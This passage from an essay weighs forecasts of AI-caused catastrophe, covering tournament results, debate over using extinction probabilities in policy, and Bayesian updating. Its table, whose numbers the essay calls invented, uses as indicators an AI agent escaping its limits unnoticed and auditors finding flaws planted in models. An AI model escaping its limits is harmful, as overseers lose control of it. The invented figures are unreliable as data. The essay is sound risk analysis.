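The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions had different views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results give us no reason to favor either the worried forecasters or the relaxed ones. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions, but we can't tell yet because nobody knows which of the long-term forecasts are right.

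The tournament's results do weaken one argument for trusting superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if we give weight to any of these estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have usually done better than subject experts. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on this tournament's AI questions.

Near-term questions are more relevant to some survival paths than to others. Somebody who repeatedly underestimates AI progress has probably overestimated the chance of a technical plateau. If the moderate optimist, who gave each of the four paths a 50% chance, lowers the chance of a plateau to 20% for this reason, the risk of catastrophe rises from 6.25% to 10%. But a person could forecast every benchmark score correctly and still be badly wrong about whether powerful systems will share our goals or whether governments will agree on a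 ban.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The outcome will be some evidence of who understood the speed of AI progress, but weaker evidence of who understood the danger.

### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a government restricting people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to those it burdens, such as developers who would lose access to open AI models, and that it can't do so with a number that has no good basis. They don't object to companies and researchers using these probabilities, or in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

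They consider three ways to justify a probability, one of which is to look at how often similar events have happened. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no set of past events closely resembles extinction by AI. We can learn almost nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extending the trend from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that this would be the risk from present AI, not from the future systems that people worry about.

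A reliable theory can sometimes replace past cases. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often it strikes and how much damage it does. There is no comparable theory of AI progress and politics, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Their estimates in the tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more, and the reasons they gave were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

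Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. With so little evidence to change their minds, they may keep the views they arrived with. These biases are plausible, but we can't tell from them how large the error is. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want to restrict freedom have to make their case first.

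Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use, mean very different things to different people. Changes in a forecast can also be useful even if its level is uncertain. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing articles that said an invasion was unlikely. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasts can help with an event that has few close precedents, but those forecasters had new evidence every week and an answer within three months, and people forecasting AI catastrophe have had neither.

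Hickman's best argument is that people who give numbers have to show how their beliefs fit together. In one of her examples, a sceptic gives AI extinction a chance of one in a million and a large AI-assisted cyberattack a chance of 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it, gives one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total. Learning that a 1% event has happened can multiply an estimate by at most 100. The error supports her point, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried".

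One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

Another reader asked what the probability assumes about people's response. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. A single figure is therefore very hard to interpret unless it comes with the level of effort it assumes. But the reader went too far in concluding that the probabilities are useless, since Christiano and Greenblatt have both given separate estimates for different levels of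 effort.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should treat 10% as a measurement. Their argument is less convincing when forecasters explain how they reached their estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves praise the 2022 tournament for being open about this. Their argument also doesn't allow anybody to avoid estimating, because a government that does nothing about a danger has judged it small enough to leave alone, whether or not it writes down a number.

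### Making the estimates easier to check

Using ranges instead of single numbers is a simple improvement. The alignment fan gave the four paths chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which implied a 21.6% risk of catastrophe. Suppose ranges that reflect the fan's uncertainty are 5% to 20%, 10% to 30%, 30% to 70% and 20% to 60%. The risk could then be anywhere from about 7% to 48%. All four chances are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges unless a shared factor pushes them there, but 21.6% is still far more precise than the judgements behind it.

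A forecaster can also give a direct answer first and then estimate the same total in several other ways, for instance from the four paths, from a difficulty distribution and from Greenblatt's levels of effort. If the results for the chance of survival are 78%, 60% and 85%, the forecaster's uncertainty should cover at least that range. Some of the forecaster's mistakes will affect all three results, so it is better if several people do this and write down their answers before they see anyone else's. That also reduces the temptation to stay close to a published median. The group's median will probably be better than most of its members' estimates, although it can't remove a bias they all share.

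The most useful step is to attach a dated prediction to each path. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of nearer events, but warn about vague questions. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question depended on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought passing those exams would mean little for policy. Each prediction therefore needs a clear outcome that matters to its path.

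The table shows how each of the alignment fan's starting estimates would change under Bayes' theorem. The predictions are examples, and all the numbers are invented.

| Path and prediction for the end of 2028 | Estimate now | Chance of this if the path will work | Chance of this if it will fail | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: Epoch AI's capability index has been flat for a year while spending on computing rose | 10% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
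| Cultural plateau: the United States and China have accepted binding limits on training, with inspections | 20% | 40% | 4% | 71% | 14% |
| Alignment: auditors find at least 90% of the flaws that others have secretly planted in leading models | 50% | 70% | 35% | 67% | 32% |
| Oversight: an AI agent has escaped its limits for over a week before anyone noticed | 40% | 15% | 45% | 18% | 51% |

The risk of catastrophe falls from 21.6% to about 14% if progress doesn't stall, no treaty appears, the auditors succeed and no agent escapes for that long. It rises to about 46% if there is still no stall or treaty but the auditors fail and an agent does escape for that long. Both figures treat each result as evidence about one path only. A long escape would also make alignment look harder, so the second figure is probably too low.

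Writing down the middle columns in advance matters more than getting them exactly right. After an escape, an optimist will be tempted to say they expected it all along, and a pessimist may say the same after a good audit. A dated record shows whether they did. Writing predictions down also identifies forecasters who can't name any result by 2028 that would move their estimate for a path by more than a few points. They should either look for a better prediction or admit that their estimate rests on a general outlook that evidence from the next few years won't test.
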